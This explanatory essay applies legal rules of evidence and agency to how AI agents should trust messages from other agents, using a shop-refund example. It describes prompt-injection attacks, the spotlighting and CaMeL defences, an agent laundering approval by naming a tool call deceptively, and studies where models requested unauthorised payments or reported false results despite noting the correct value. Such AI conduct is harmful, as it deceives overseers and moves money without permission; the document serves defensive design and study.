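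B has to trust that the notary isn't working with A, unless B acts as the notary. And the proof covers only what the server sent. If a customer wrote "Alice has approved this refund" in the comment field, TLSNotary would prove that the comment was there, but not that Alice had approved the refund.

### What agents use in 2026

Software companies already use build provenance, and some are extending it to agents. The TODO Group (2026) describes a demonstration that uses in-toto and SLSA to record how an AI agent produced a piece of code and which people approved it. The records can move with the code to another site. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes software that checks SLSA provenance attached to an agent's signed card. These records help B judge where some code or an agent came from, but they don't cover the agent's recent actions.

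Evidence about actions is much less common. Figuera describes several products that already sign records of agents' tool calls, but the agent's operator usually controls the signing. In *AgentLair Now Issues Verifiable Agent Receipts via SCITT*, Pico announces that the AgentLair platform now gives every agent action a receipt that outsiders can check, though this is a vendor's account of its own product. The proposals by Emirdag and Toraman are individual drafts that no IETF working group has adopted. The format for logging whole conversations that Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) proposed in February, in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, was also an unadopted individual draft.

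The called service could sign a receipt, but Figuera puts adoption of the protocol for this in 2026 at zero. PCM has working software, but its rules for being carried in A2A and MCP messages are still drafts, and Ghosh's own A2A gateway passes the evidence along without checking it. Neither hardware attestation nor TLSNotary appears among the agent protocols that Ghosh compares. For now, B will usually receive A's statement without any of this evidence attached.

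### Who certifies the record, and who objects?

PCM resembles a certificate under Rule 902(13) because both allow a machine's record to be authenticated without a live witness. In PCM, B's operator does most of what the certifying person would do, by vetting the signer and executor and adding the signer's key to the list B trusts. SLSA describes the same arrangement, in which a security engineer examines a build platform and other systems then automatically accept its signed records. The signature on each later record shows only that the trusted signer issued it.

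B's verifier does part of an opponent's work by checking every message for a fixed list of problems: the signature is forged, the record belongs to another run, the command doesn't match, or the result is only A's word. It never skips a check to save time, as a lawyer might skip an objection. But it can't add checks of its own, and the early version of PCM had none for the address with a leading zero until the benchmark exposed the problem.

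The verifier also cannot look for its own evidence. In court, an opponent who doubted A's test result could demand the build server's full history and find the later failure. Checking the history would probably have exposed the five stale test results that PCM accepted. If the refund is large enough to justify the delay, B can do a similar check by asking the build server for the latest run on the current version.

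Ghosh's signer logs the hash and recipient of every message it signs, so an auditor can also challenge A's claim later by comparing it with everything else in the log. However, B will have paid the refund by then.

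## When does an approval passed on by another agent count as permission?

A's statement about Alice differs from its other two because Alice can make the refund permitted simply by saying so. If she writes "I approve refunds up to $200 on order 81", her words are the permission. Lawyers call such words an operative act, and the hearsay rule doesn't apply to them. A's message "Alice approved this refund" doesn't itself permit the refund. It only reports that she gave an approval, and that report can be false.

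A message from Alice herself can also be only a report of an approval. If she writes "I approved that one yesterday," she is describing an earlier act and may be thinking of a different order. A screenshot of her answering "fine" is also only a report when A supplies it, because A chose what to capture and Alice may have been answering another question.

B can get only records of the test, but it can often get the approval itself, such as a text signed with Alice's key or an entry she made in the shop's approval system. B should therefore look for the approval, and A only has to deliver it or say where it is. B must still check that the approval is genuine, covers this refund and remains in force.

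### Who can establish an agent's authority?

A might instead claim that it can give approval itself, and write, "The shop has authorised me to approve refunds." The law has long dealt with people who make such claims. Lawyers call a person who acts for someone else an agent, and the person they act for a principal, but "representative" is clearer here because "agent" could also mean an AI agent.

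Under Rule 801(d)(2), a person's own statement is not enough to establish that they were someone's representative. According to the drafters' notes, the judge also looks at who the speaker was, the context, and any corroborating evidence. Agency law has a similar rule about the power to make contracts, because otherwise anyone could bind a company by claiming to represent it.

A representative has actual authority if the principal gave it permission through words or conduct. It has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that it has permission.

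Suppose the shop's website tells suppliers that A handles its orders, and the shop has paid for every order A has placed. The shop then privately limits A to $1,000 per order, and A orders $1,500 worth of chargers. If a court treated A like a human representative, the shop would probably have to pay a supplier that had no way of knowing about the limit. A supplier that knew about the limit could not rely on the website or the past payments as evidence of A's authority to place the order.

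Apparent authority determines who bears the loss when a representative exceeds its real permission. It is useful to a supplier's agent, which can't see the shop's internal rules, but B works for the shop and should apply the real limit. B can still use the idea that evidence of authority has to come from the principal, which here is the shop. A card listing A's powers is therefore evidence of A's authority only if the shop signed it, because a card signed by A is just A's own claim.

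Authority is harder to trace back to a principal when agents from several companies are involved. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, observes that recent scholarship on AI and agency law assumes one principal directing one agent. But a coordinating agent may choose specialist agents while it works, so no person chose that combination, and the company that deployed the coordinator may not know which other agents took part. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, including each agent's developer and the instructions it received. Such records would help a court assign blame, but they wouldn't give any of those agents permission.

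### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude takes instructions from its principals, which are Anthropic, operators (mostly companies that build products with Claude) and users. Which of these an entity is depends on its role in the conversation, so another AI agent can be a principal. For example, an orchestrator that gives tasks to sub-agents is their operator or user.

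A sub-agent doesn't have authority over its orchestrator, however. The orchestrator should treat a sub-agent's output as a "conversational input", a category that also includes search results, documents and tool outputs. Claude should use judgement about how far to believe such inputs. It might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and be sceptical of an unreliable website. It should treat any instructions in these inputs as information, not commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should take note of them but decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. Claude also doesn't have to follow instructions from an outside agent, such as one negotiating for somebody else.

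If B ran on Claude, it would therefore treat "refund $120" as an instruction from a principal if A were B's orchestrator, and as information if A were an outside agent or B's own sub-agent.

Even a principal can't pass on more trust than it has. An operator can extend what users may do, but only up to its own permissions. Anthropic also says that if a user's message contains text supposedly from the operator, and nothing verifies that, Claude is right to be wary of giving the text more than a user's level of trust. By the same reasoning, A doesn't gain Alice's powers by quoting her.

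Claude can be less wary of unverified text that calls for more caution. This suggests that if A reports that Alice has withdrawn her approval, B can hold the payment at once and then check, because a mistaken hold only delays the payment, whereas if A reports that she has raised the limit to $500, B should check before it pays anything.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which is revised from time to time, outlines the behaviour OpenAI intends for the models in its products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as the Chain of Command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. If A's message counts as untrusted data, an instruction in it has no authority of its own, whoever A says it came from.

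Both companies' documents describe how a model should behave, but a model may not follow them, so a shop shouldn't rely on the documents alone to protect its money.

### What did Alice say yes to?

Even a genuine approval from the right person may be for something other than what an agent later uses it to justify. Ghosh found a simple version of this problem in an early draft of PCM. Agents choose the names of their tool calls, so an agent could ask to read a file and name that call `refund-81-approved`. If Alice saw nothing wrong with reading the file, she would approve the call. The agent could then truthfully claim that Alice had approved `refund-81-approved`, and the draft would mark the claim as proven.

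PCM now requires three linked records: Alice's approval, the request she was answering, and the signer's record of the call. The verifier also reports which tool the call used and, if A has revealed them, the call's details, so a reader can see that Alice agreed to a file being read.

Alice might also have approved a $5 refund when the message asks for $50. Ghosh at first left receivers to compare the two, but this proved unsafe in the benchmark. The sender can now ask the verifier to compare them, and the verifier accepts the approval only if Alice approved the same tool with exactly the same details, or if her approval created the grant that the message relies on. Under the first test, Alice's approval of a $120 refund on order 81 also matches every later request for the same refund, including a second one she never intended. To permit only one refund, Alice has to include something unique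 to it in her approval, such as a request number.

People often approve an action by clicking a button in the agent's own window. Under AIMS, a draft from an IETF working group, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" (as quoted by Zhao) and must be tied to a grant from an authorisation server. With a refund, for example, A's harness draws the window and records the click, so a faulty or malicious harness could show Alice $120 and request $720, or record a click that never happened. If she signs in to a separate server and approves the terms there, the harness can't do either.

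The terms of a grant can be exact. Under Zhao's invented email policy, a click in the chat window is not enough. Each grant must contain a hash of the attachment, so the agent can't swap the document after a person has approved it. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together. Grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

The person behind such a click may still have meant to send the email, but the record shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under that person's account. Even a flawless grant of permission can't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

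AIMS is unfinished, and it leaves each company to decide which actions need a grant. Zhao also notes that AIMS's minimum audit record includes the action but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum without showing where an email went.

### Passing Alice's limit to another agent

Alice can't approve every step of a long job, so A may need to hand part of her permission to another agent. PCM handles this with a chain of grants. A named person must approve the exact terms of the first grant, called the root. Each later grant can narrow the permission it passes on but never widen it.

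To get a root grant, A proposes who may use it, for what kind of request, within what limits, until when, and whether that agent may delegate. The signer issues the grant only if a person on the shop's list of approvers agrees to exactly those terms. That person can't be the one A is running for, and A can't approve its own proposal. Each approval produces one grant, which lasts at most 24 hours. No root grant can exist unless the shop sets up a step for asking a person.

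In Ghosh's example, Alice's grant lasts an hour and A cannot delegate it. Suppose instead that she lets A delegate. Her grant allows refunds of up to $200 on order 81 until 3:00 pm. A wants a returns agent to finish the job, so it asks the signer for a second grant in that agent's name. The table shows how the signer would treat six versions of the second grant.

| Terms for the returns agent | Result | Reason |
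|---|---|---|
| At most $150, order 81, until 2:30 | Issued | Every limit is at least as strict as Alice's |
| Between $50 and $150, order 81, until 2:30 | Issued | A may add limits |
| At most $250, order 81, until 2:30 | Refused | The amount exceeds Alice's limit |
| At most $100, until 2:30 | Refused | Without an order number, the grant would cover any order |
| At most $150, order number at least 81 and at most 81, until 2:30 | Refused | The terms mean the same as "order 81", but the signer doesn't combine limits |
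| At most $150, order 81, until 4:00 | Refused | The grant would outlast Alice's |

The signer checks that, for each limit in the first grant, the second contains a limit on the same field that implies it. For example, "at most $150" implies "at most $200". If the second grant passes this test, every request that satisfies its limits also satisfies those in Alice's grant. The same holds after any number of delegations, because each one that passes can only keep or narrow the set of requests that satisfy the limits. The test is stricter than it needs to be, as the fifth row shows, but different programs can easily apply it in the same way.

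Suppose the signer issues the grant in the first row, and at 2:10 the returns agent asks B for $120. B's verifier checks the signatures, the link between the two grants, the expiry times and the sender's name. It then checks the request against both grants, and the $120 request passes. A request for $180 would fail because it exceeds the returns agent's own limit, although Alice would have allowed it. B has to trust the signer and decide for itself whether Alice's approval counts, but it doesn't have to trust A or the returns agent about the limits.

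The limits apply to each request separately. PCM refuses a second copy of the same message, but the returns agent could send two new messages asking for $120 each. Both would be within the limit, and B would pay $240. If Alice means $200 in total, B or the payment server has to keep a running total.

PCM also has no way to revoke a grant. If Alice changes her mind at 2:05, the grants remain valid until they expire, which is a good reason to give them short lifetimes. If an injected instruction takes over the returns agent, the agent can request anything its own grant allows. That grant caps each false refund at $150, but it doesn't show that the customer is owed anything.

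Older designs such as Macaroons and Biscuit also let a holder narrow a permission before passing it on, and the holder can do this without asking anyone. PCM's agents hold no keys, so they have to ask the signer each time.

The payment protocols AP2 and Verifiable Intent use a related method, in which signed records called mandates set out the constraints on a purchase and when the authorisation ends. For instance, a user might authorise an agent to buy headphones for at most $150 by Friday, and a merchant could check the mandate instead of taking the agent's word. ANP, another agent protocol, signs requests but carries no such permission, and its specification states that authentication alone does not imply business authority.

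### How many signers would an attacker need?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested how language models behave when they receive approvals of this kind. Their opening example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved, although a message says otherwise. They describe a system of agents with three separate structures:

- **Communication:** a graph of which agents can send messages to which others.
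- **Authorisation:** a list, for each protected action, of the groups of signers whose joint signatures are enough to permit it.
- **Execution:** a graph of which agents can request each action, and whether the tool checks the signatures before it acts.

Delivering messages, requesting actions and authorising them are separate roles, and an agent can have one without the others. A relay can deliver Alice's approval without having the power to approve anything, and an agent that can ask the payment server for a refund may have no power to authorise one.

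The authority cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. If 𝒬 is the list of sufficient groups, the cut is the size of the smallest group Q on that list:

κ = min |Q|, for Q in 𝒬

| Who must sign | Authority cut |
|---|---|
| Alice | 1 |
| Alice and the finance manager | 2 |
| Any two of three managers | 2 |
| The finance director alone, or any two managers | 1 |

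The last row shows that the easiest route determines the cut, however demanding the others are. The number of relays doesn't affect the cut, because a relay can't sign for anyone. The calculation assumes that each signer controls a separate key and that honest signers don't endorse false claims. If Alice's and the finance manager's keys are on the same server, an attacker who breaks into it can produce both signatures. A manager who signs whatever Alice has signed also adds little protection.

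A cut of two makes forgery harder, but it doesn't predict whether a model will ask for a payment without a valid proof, which Zhu and colleagues had to measure separately.

### Do models ask for payments nobody authorised?

The researchers wrote tasks in pairs that show the model the same claim, such as "the expense is approved". A hidden record supports the claim in one version and contradicts it in the other. The model can request the payment, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. It cannot know which version it has, so if a signature makes it request more payments in both, the signature has made it rely more on the claim without helping it tell true claims from false ones.

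In a study of 24 tasks, signed approvals led two models to request more payments, whether or not the payments were justified. When the message came with an authenticated delegation of authority, Claude Sonnet 5 requested 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more of the unjustified payments, and Nemotron 3 Super requested 33.3 to 37.5 points more. Requests for justified payments rose by similar amounts, and the gap between the justified and unjustified versions stayed within about four points of zero.

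Acting on a properly signed approval isn't necessarily a mistake, since that is what approvals are for. But the result is no evidence that the models got better at spotting false approvals. The study also combined proof of the sender's identity with a grant of authority, so it can't show which of the two affected the models' behavior.

A later study of 60 tasks varied only how the message described its source, and none of the descriptions granted any authority. The table shows how often three models requested payments that the hidden record contradicted.

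| Information with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Words asserting authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope source details | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Details with no bearing on authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

The rates for justified payments were much the same. Claude requested none of these either, so its perfect record on the false claims came from never acting. Llama requested nearly everything unless the details were out of date or out of scope, and even then it requested almost half. Nemotron oddly stopped requesting payments when given a verified identity, and requested far more when given details meant to be irrelevant. The second change makes it hard to tell what effect the verified identity had. An operator therefore can't assume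 that information about a message's source will make an agent more careful, or even change its behaviour in a predictable direction.

The researchers also sent claims through different arrangements of relays. When the final text stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, defined as at least ten points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. This is reasonable, since the receiving model had no information about the route.

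When relays could rewrite the text, the rate of unjustified payments sometimes differed greatly between routes. Under one signing rule, it was 33.3 points lower on one route than on another with GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points lower with Claude, but 6.7 points higher with Llama and unchanged with Nemotron. These figures support forwarding Alice's exact words, but they don't show that long chains are worse, because the routes differed in several ways besides length and no large effect recurred in three models.

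### Let the payment tool check the proof

One study used 48 tasks in which the proof of authorisation was invalid, and tested each model on 240 cases with a false claim. Llama requested the payment in 54.2% of these cases, Nemotron in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude in none. The payment tool's gate, ordinary code that checks the proof before the tool acts, blocked all of these payments.

The zero was guaranteed, because the gate rejected invalid proofs and the models had no way around it. But the comparison shows why a shop should record requests as well as payments. If it counted only payments, all four models would look equally safe, and it would discover that two weren't only when someone connected them to a tool without a gate.

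A refusal also doesn't have to end the job. After each of the 257 refusals, the model received an up-to-date copy of the official record, and every time it chose a safe next step. These safe choices may be due more to the record than to the models, since it gave them the fact they had been missing.

In another test, the researchers damaged proofs in ten ways. Only reusing an old proof made a large difference in at least three models. It reduced requests by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. A model can detect an old date in the text, but it can't detect that a signature doesn't match its key, so code has to check the signature.

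Like any signature check, the gate can confirm that a request carries enough of the right signatures, but it can't detect whether an attacker was using the signers' keys. Zhu and colleagues ran 80 tasks with Llama under three rules: one signer, two required signers, and any two of three. No unjustified payment went through when the attacker had compromised too few signers to satisfy the rule, but all such payments went through once the attacker had compromised enough.

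The second figure mostly confirms how the gate works, and the first is weak evidence of how Llama behaves in general. A model entered this test only if it had behaved as expected in a pilot, which excluded Claude and Nemotron even though their answers were correctly formatted. In the other studies, Llama had asked for nearly every unsigned payment and more than half of those with invalid proofs.

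An earlier study with Claude and Nemotron had more mixed results. When one signature was enough, Claude requested no unjustified payments if the signer was honest, but 40% of them if an attacker had compromised the signer. When two particular people had to sign, it requested none with one signer compromised and 33.3% with both compromised. Nemotron requested 40% to 50% of unjustified payments even when every signer was honest and no valid proof of the false claim could exist. Requiring more signers can also make an agent less useful. When any two of three people had to sign, Claude requested only 0.8% of the justified payments.

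All the tasks were artificial, so the rates don't show how often deployed agents make such requests. The studies of relays, invalid proofs and damaged proofs covered all four models, but each of the other studies covered only one to three. The researchers excluded an attempt to test the three structures together, which failed because some relays produced messages in the wrong format.

Zhu and colleagues suggest combining checks of the source, whether the authorisation covers the action, and, independently, the facts, though they didn't test the combination. For the refund, the payment server would verify Alice's grant in code and look up order 81 for itself before sending $120. If a thief had used Alice's key, the grant would still pass, but the server could refuse if the order had never existed or the customer had already been refunded.

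## Where do the rules of evidence fail as a guide for agents?

Courts built their rules of evidence for trials, where a judge screens the evidence, witnesses risk punishment for lying, an opponent objects, the disputed events are over, and the law fixes in advance how sure the fact-finder must be. B works without most of these conditions, so a rule that is sensible in court may be no help to B unless B's operator supplies the conditions it depends on.

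### A model has read the message before it can disregard it

Telling jurors to disregard something they have already heard doesn't fully work. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* summarises a meta-analysis of jury experiments in which inadmissible evidence still affected verdicts after such an instruction. The effect was small but robust. For evidence that favoured the prosecution, it was larger when the judge gave no reason for the exclusion. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, reports experiments in which judges also struggled to disregard such information.

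Language models don't reliably disregard what they have read either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs the prompt included a score from a supposed earlier grader. The researchers had picked this score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average grade fell by 0.7 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The researchers tried a warning to disregard the earlier score on one model and one task, and it did not reduce the shift. In a separate experiment with business data, a wrong earlier label turned 10% of correct judgements into wrong ones, though a warning helped somewhat in that case.

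Warnings do better against false facts. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. When three agents voted, a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points, and it didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Operators should probably include such a warning because it has little downside, but it doesn't fully restore accuracy.

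Injected instructions are a harder case. A common defence called spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it from the user's request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested spotlighting and nine other defences on five models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of a standard attack rose from 87% with no defence to 90% with spotlighting in messaging cases, and from 51% to 59% in travel cases. Spotlighting worked better on DeepSeek V4 Flash, where the rate fell from 43% to 32% in messaging cases and from 18% to 4% in travel cases.

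Some models resist injection much better than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers consider these rates an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. But even a 0.5% rate is a concern when an attacker can keep trying without penalty. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

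A successful attack may also leave no visible trace, so B can't treat a finished job as a sign that nothing went wrong. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised on average. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as a legitimate step in the job, and it completed the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

The best reply is to keep the message away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) on this principle. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model writes a plan from the trusted request alone, and a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. The plan is a short program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software that runs it labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against the operator's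 policy before each tool call. For the refund, it could work like this:

1. The operator tells B to handle A's refund request. The planning model, which has not seen the request, writes a program that extracts an order number and an amount, looks up the order, checks for Alice's grant and pays the customer.
2. The quarantined model reads A's message and returns "81" and "$120".
3. The software stores both values with the label "from A".
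4. Before paying, the software applies the policy, which might require the customer's account number to come from the shop's server.

Suppose A's message contains an instruction to send the money to a different account. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can't add a step to the plan. It can only return a wrong value for something the plan already requires, and the policy rejects an account number labelled "from A". An attacker could still get the model to return $720 instead of $120, so the policy must also compare the amount with the order and the grant. B also can't use CaMeL to find out whether the tests passed, because CaMeL only ensures that a statement from A stays labelled as A's.

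### What can replace the oath and cross-examination?

A witness who lies under oath can go to prison and lose the trust of people who matter to them. Neither prospect deters an agent, but its operator can lose money. One proposition ComplexDiscovery sets for debate is that delegating to an agent "transfers the work but not the duty".

Whether anyone can enforce that duty depends on the kind of system the agents operate in. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation runs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the shop runs A, it can switch A off after a false report. If a supplier runs A, the supplier can be made liable under the contract. On the open internet, a sender caught lying can return a minute later with a new key and a clean record. Reputation is therefore useful to B only when a new identity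 is hard to get, or when the record attaches to a company rather than to a key.

B can question an agent more easily than a lawyer can question a witness, because the agent answers at once and never tires. However, the same model gives every answer. Suppose 10% of A's reports are wrong. In 8% of all reports, the error comes from something in A's context, such as a misleading summary, and affects every answer. In the other 2%, the error is a random slip. If B asks twice and gets the same answer, the chance that the answer is wrong falls only from 10% to about 8.4%. Further questions can't bring it below 8%.

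An agent may also have doubts that it doesn't report. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents asked a sub-agent to summarise documents, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. The agents could not see the documents, so, like B, they could check the claim only against what they already knew. Across 14 models, they repeated the false claim 40% of the time on average. In the available reasoning traces, which also cover search and code tools, some agents questioned a result and wrote down the correct value, then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. Telling agents to verify results reduced errors with all three kinds of tool.

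This is a good reason for B to ask A directly about its doubts, but a weaker reason to ask more copies of A. Becker and colleagues let three copies of a model debate a question after one of them had read a false passage. The debate was no better than a majority vote among three separate copies, one of which had read the same passage. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 points worse under voting. When two or all three copies had read the passage, debate beat the simple vote by up to 24 points, possibly because the models could draw on what they had learned in training. Training would not help much with the refund, since it doesn't show whether the shop's tests passed this morning.

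*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), an analysis of that year's incidents involving autonomous agents, describes a similar failure outside the laboratory. Agents built plans around a false claim that a scorer would inspect their transcripts for legitimacy. They got the idea from a document and from one another, and kept confirming each other's claims. They later started signing messages, which made it easier to tell who was speaking but did not connect the claim to any real scorer.

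B's questions are therefore most useful when it can check A's answers against a record that A didn't write.

A's operator can also restart A from an earlier point with one item removed, which no court can do with a human witness. If the operator deletes the customer's comment on order 81 and A no longer reports Alice's approval, the report probably came from the comment. If A still reports it, the report may be true or may rest on some other mistake. B can't run this test on a supplier's agent without the supplier's help.

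### Nobody is there to object

Several shortcuts that courts allow depend on the other side getting a chance to object. Certificates under Rule 902, for example, require advance notice. In English civil cases, section 2 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* requires a party that plans to use hearsay to give the other side reasonable notice and, on request, further details. If the party fails to do so, the hearsay is still admissible, but the court may give it less weight. Under section 3, court rules may let the other side call and cross-examine the absent speaker.

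These rules put the evidence in front of someone who wants to find fault with it. When agent A asks agent B for a refund, the shop's owner stands to lose money but usually doesn't know about the request, so they can't challenge it.

An opponent in a lawsuit can also ask what a record was never designed to capture, whereas B sees only the fields that exist. In a model essay, ComplexDiscovery describes a log that stores the name of the person who approved an action but not how long the request was on their screen. Such a log can prove that the person approved the action, but not that they thought about it. The essay also calls agent logs a first draft of the operator's defence. The accompanying critique rejects the suggestion of bad motives but keeps the narrower point that somebody designed the log and that an opponent should be able to examine the design.

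B's operator can create an opponent in several ways. The easiest is to have B tell Alice about every refund over $100 and wait ten minutes for her to object before paying. This works only if Alice reads the notices, and she may stop reading them if nearly all are routine. The operator could also assign a second agent to look for evidence against each large request. That agent needs its own access to the build server and the payment server. Otherwise it can only reread the records that A chose to send, and it will miss the nine failed runs that A left out.

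A third possibility is to audit a random sample of refunds after paying them. Suppose the shop audits 5% of requests, an audit always detects a false request, and A's operator then has to return the $120 and pay a penalty. A false request gains $120 in 95% of cases, so cheating loses money on average only if the penalty exceeds 0.95 × $120 / 0.05, or $2,280. A contract with a known supplier can include such a penalty, but the shop can't collect it from a sender whom nobody can find.

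### The facts can change before B acts

An agent's message can become misleading before the recipient acts on it, but a fact put to a jury, such as whether a traffic light was red last March, does not change while the jury deliberates. "The refund tests passed" and "nobody has refunded order 81 yet" can both become misleading between A's message and B's payment. All ten lies that got past Ghosh's verifier relied on a result that later events had made out of date.

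The risk grows with the age of the message. Suppose changes break the refund software at random times, once every ten hours on average. The chance that a pass still holds after *t* hours is then e^(−t/10), or about 90% after one hour and 61% after five. But if the shop releases software only on Mondays, a pass from Tuesday still holds on Friday, so a fixed age limit for all evidence would be a poor rule.

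B could ask a model to judge whether information is out of date, but the model may rely too much on the record of changes it is given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if documents were still current, using a record of amendments with some links missing. The models tended to follow the record rather than the evidence. Real amendment records often have missing links, and some also have wrong ones. B should instead get the current state from the system that holds it, as late as possible.

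Even if agents check immediately before paying, two of them could each see that order 81 has no refund and then each pay $120. The payment server has to prevent this by checking for an earlier refund and recording the new one in a single step that no other request can interrupt, because no rule for weighing messages can.

### How sure does B need to be?

Courts use a few fixed standards of proof. A claimant in a US civil case usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. B can set a different standard for each action, because its operator can estimate how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

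Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, and suppose that B should act if and only if it is true. Let *a* be the loss from acting when the claim is false, and *b* the loss from refusing when it is true. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)a, and refusing has an expected loss of pb. B should act if

(1 − p)a < pb

Adding pa to both sides gives a < p(a + b), so B should act if

p > a/(a + b)

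If a wrongly paid refund loses $120 and a wrongly refused one costs $15 in staff time and goodwill, the threshold is 120/135, or 0.889. A report that has come through two steps, with a 0.905 chance of being right, passes. One that has come through three, with a chance of 0.8645, fails. (These figures assume that B thought a pass and a failure equally likely beforehand. If nine such claims in ten are true to begin with, the three-step report raises the probability to about 98% and easily passes.)

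The civil standard of proof is the special case in which both mistakes are equally bad, so a = b and the threshold is one half. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909. The table uses invented losses to show how much the threshold can vary between the actions of a single agent.

| Action | Loss if B acts wrongly | Loss if B refuses wrongly | Threshold |
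|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a payment after a report that Alice withdrew her approval | $1 | $120 | 0.008 |
| Send a free replacement cable | $4 | $15 | 0.21 |
| Refund $120 | $120 | $15 | 0.889 |
| Delete old customer records on request | $1,000,000 | $15 | 0.999985 |

The first row shows why B can act on a very doubtful message that only asks for caution. The last row shows a limit of the method, because the operator would need about 200,000 consecutive reports without an error to establish with 95% confidence that A's reports are wrong no more often than that threshold allows. For actions like this, it is more realistic to look for evidence that doesn't depend on A, or to keep a backup so that the action can be reversed.

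B can also look for more evidence before deciding. At a probability of 0.905, the expected loss is $11.40 from paying and about $13.58 from refusing. If B can settle the question for less than $11.40, it should do so. A query to the build server costs almost nothing, so B should rarely need to decide on A's word alone. If the only reliable check is asking a person, which costs $5, B should pay at once when the probability is above 0.958, refuse when it is below 0.333, and ask in between.

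Shi and colleagues propose a scheme with the same three outcomes. It divides a score for trust in the agent's information and intentions by a score for the action's potential harm. The agent acts if the ratio is high, asks a person if it is middling, and refuses if it is low. The loss formula has two advantages over this ratio. An operator can measure probabilities and dollars, but it is unclear what a trust score of 0.7 means. The formula also counts the harm of refusing, which the ratio includes only if somebody builds it into the cut-off points.

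The threshold also limits how long an agent can rely on a test result. If the refund software breaks once every ten hours on average, the probability that it still works falls below 0.889 about 71 minutes after a passing test, even if the test was certain to be right.

### Should B exclude weak messages or weigh them?

Most of the US rules described so far decide whether the fact-finder may consider an item at all. Many legal systems rely much less on exclusion. In Germany and France, for example, judges generally evaluate the evidence freely. A German civil court decides whether it is convinced that an allegation is true, having considered everything in the proceedings, and has to give its reasons in the judgment. Free evaluation replaced older European rules that fixed the value of each kind of evidence, such as treating two eyewitnesses as full proof. (An agent that accepts any claim with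 two signatures would be following the older approach.)

England still excludes some hearsay in criminal trials but has largely stopped doing so in civil ones. Under section 1 of the Civil Evidence Act, courts may not exclude evidence in civil proceedings on the ground that it is hearsay, "of whatever degree". Section 4 requires the court to consider anything from which it can reasonably infer how reliable the evidence is, and lists six factors in particular.

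Suppose A writes to B at 3:00 pm: "The orchestrator confirms that the refund tests passed. The build server is busy, so please pay now." A testing agent had told the orchestrator at noon, one minute after the run, that the tests passed. The table applies the six factors to A's message as if people had made the statements.

| Factor in section 4 | A's message | Effect on weight |
|---|---|---|
| Could the party reasonably have produced the original speaker? | A could have forwarded the testing agent's report or given a run number | Lower |
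| Did the speaker make the original statement at the time of the event? | Yes, within a minute | Higher |
| Is it multiple hearsay? | Yes, it came through the orchestrator and A | Lower |
| Did anyone involved have a motive to conceal or misrepresent? | A needs a pass to complete its task | Lower |
| Was the original statement edited, joint or made for a particular purpose? | The testing agent reports after every run, so probably not | Little change |
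| Do the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper evaluation? | A discourages B from asking the build server | Much lower |

The general words of section 4 cover A's rewording of the report, but the fifth factor doesn't, because it concerns the original statement. The Act has no rule for combining the factors, and five weak points don't necessarily outweigh one strong one. The Chief Coroner's guidance, *Law sheets no 4 hearsay evidence* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2020), suggests that coroners may use the same list and warns against relying heavily on evidence that is "tinged with false motives".

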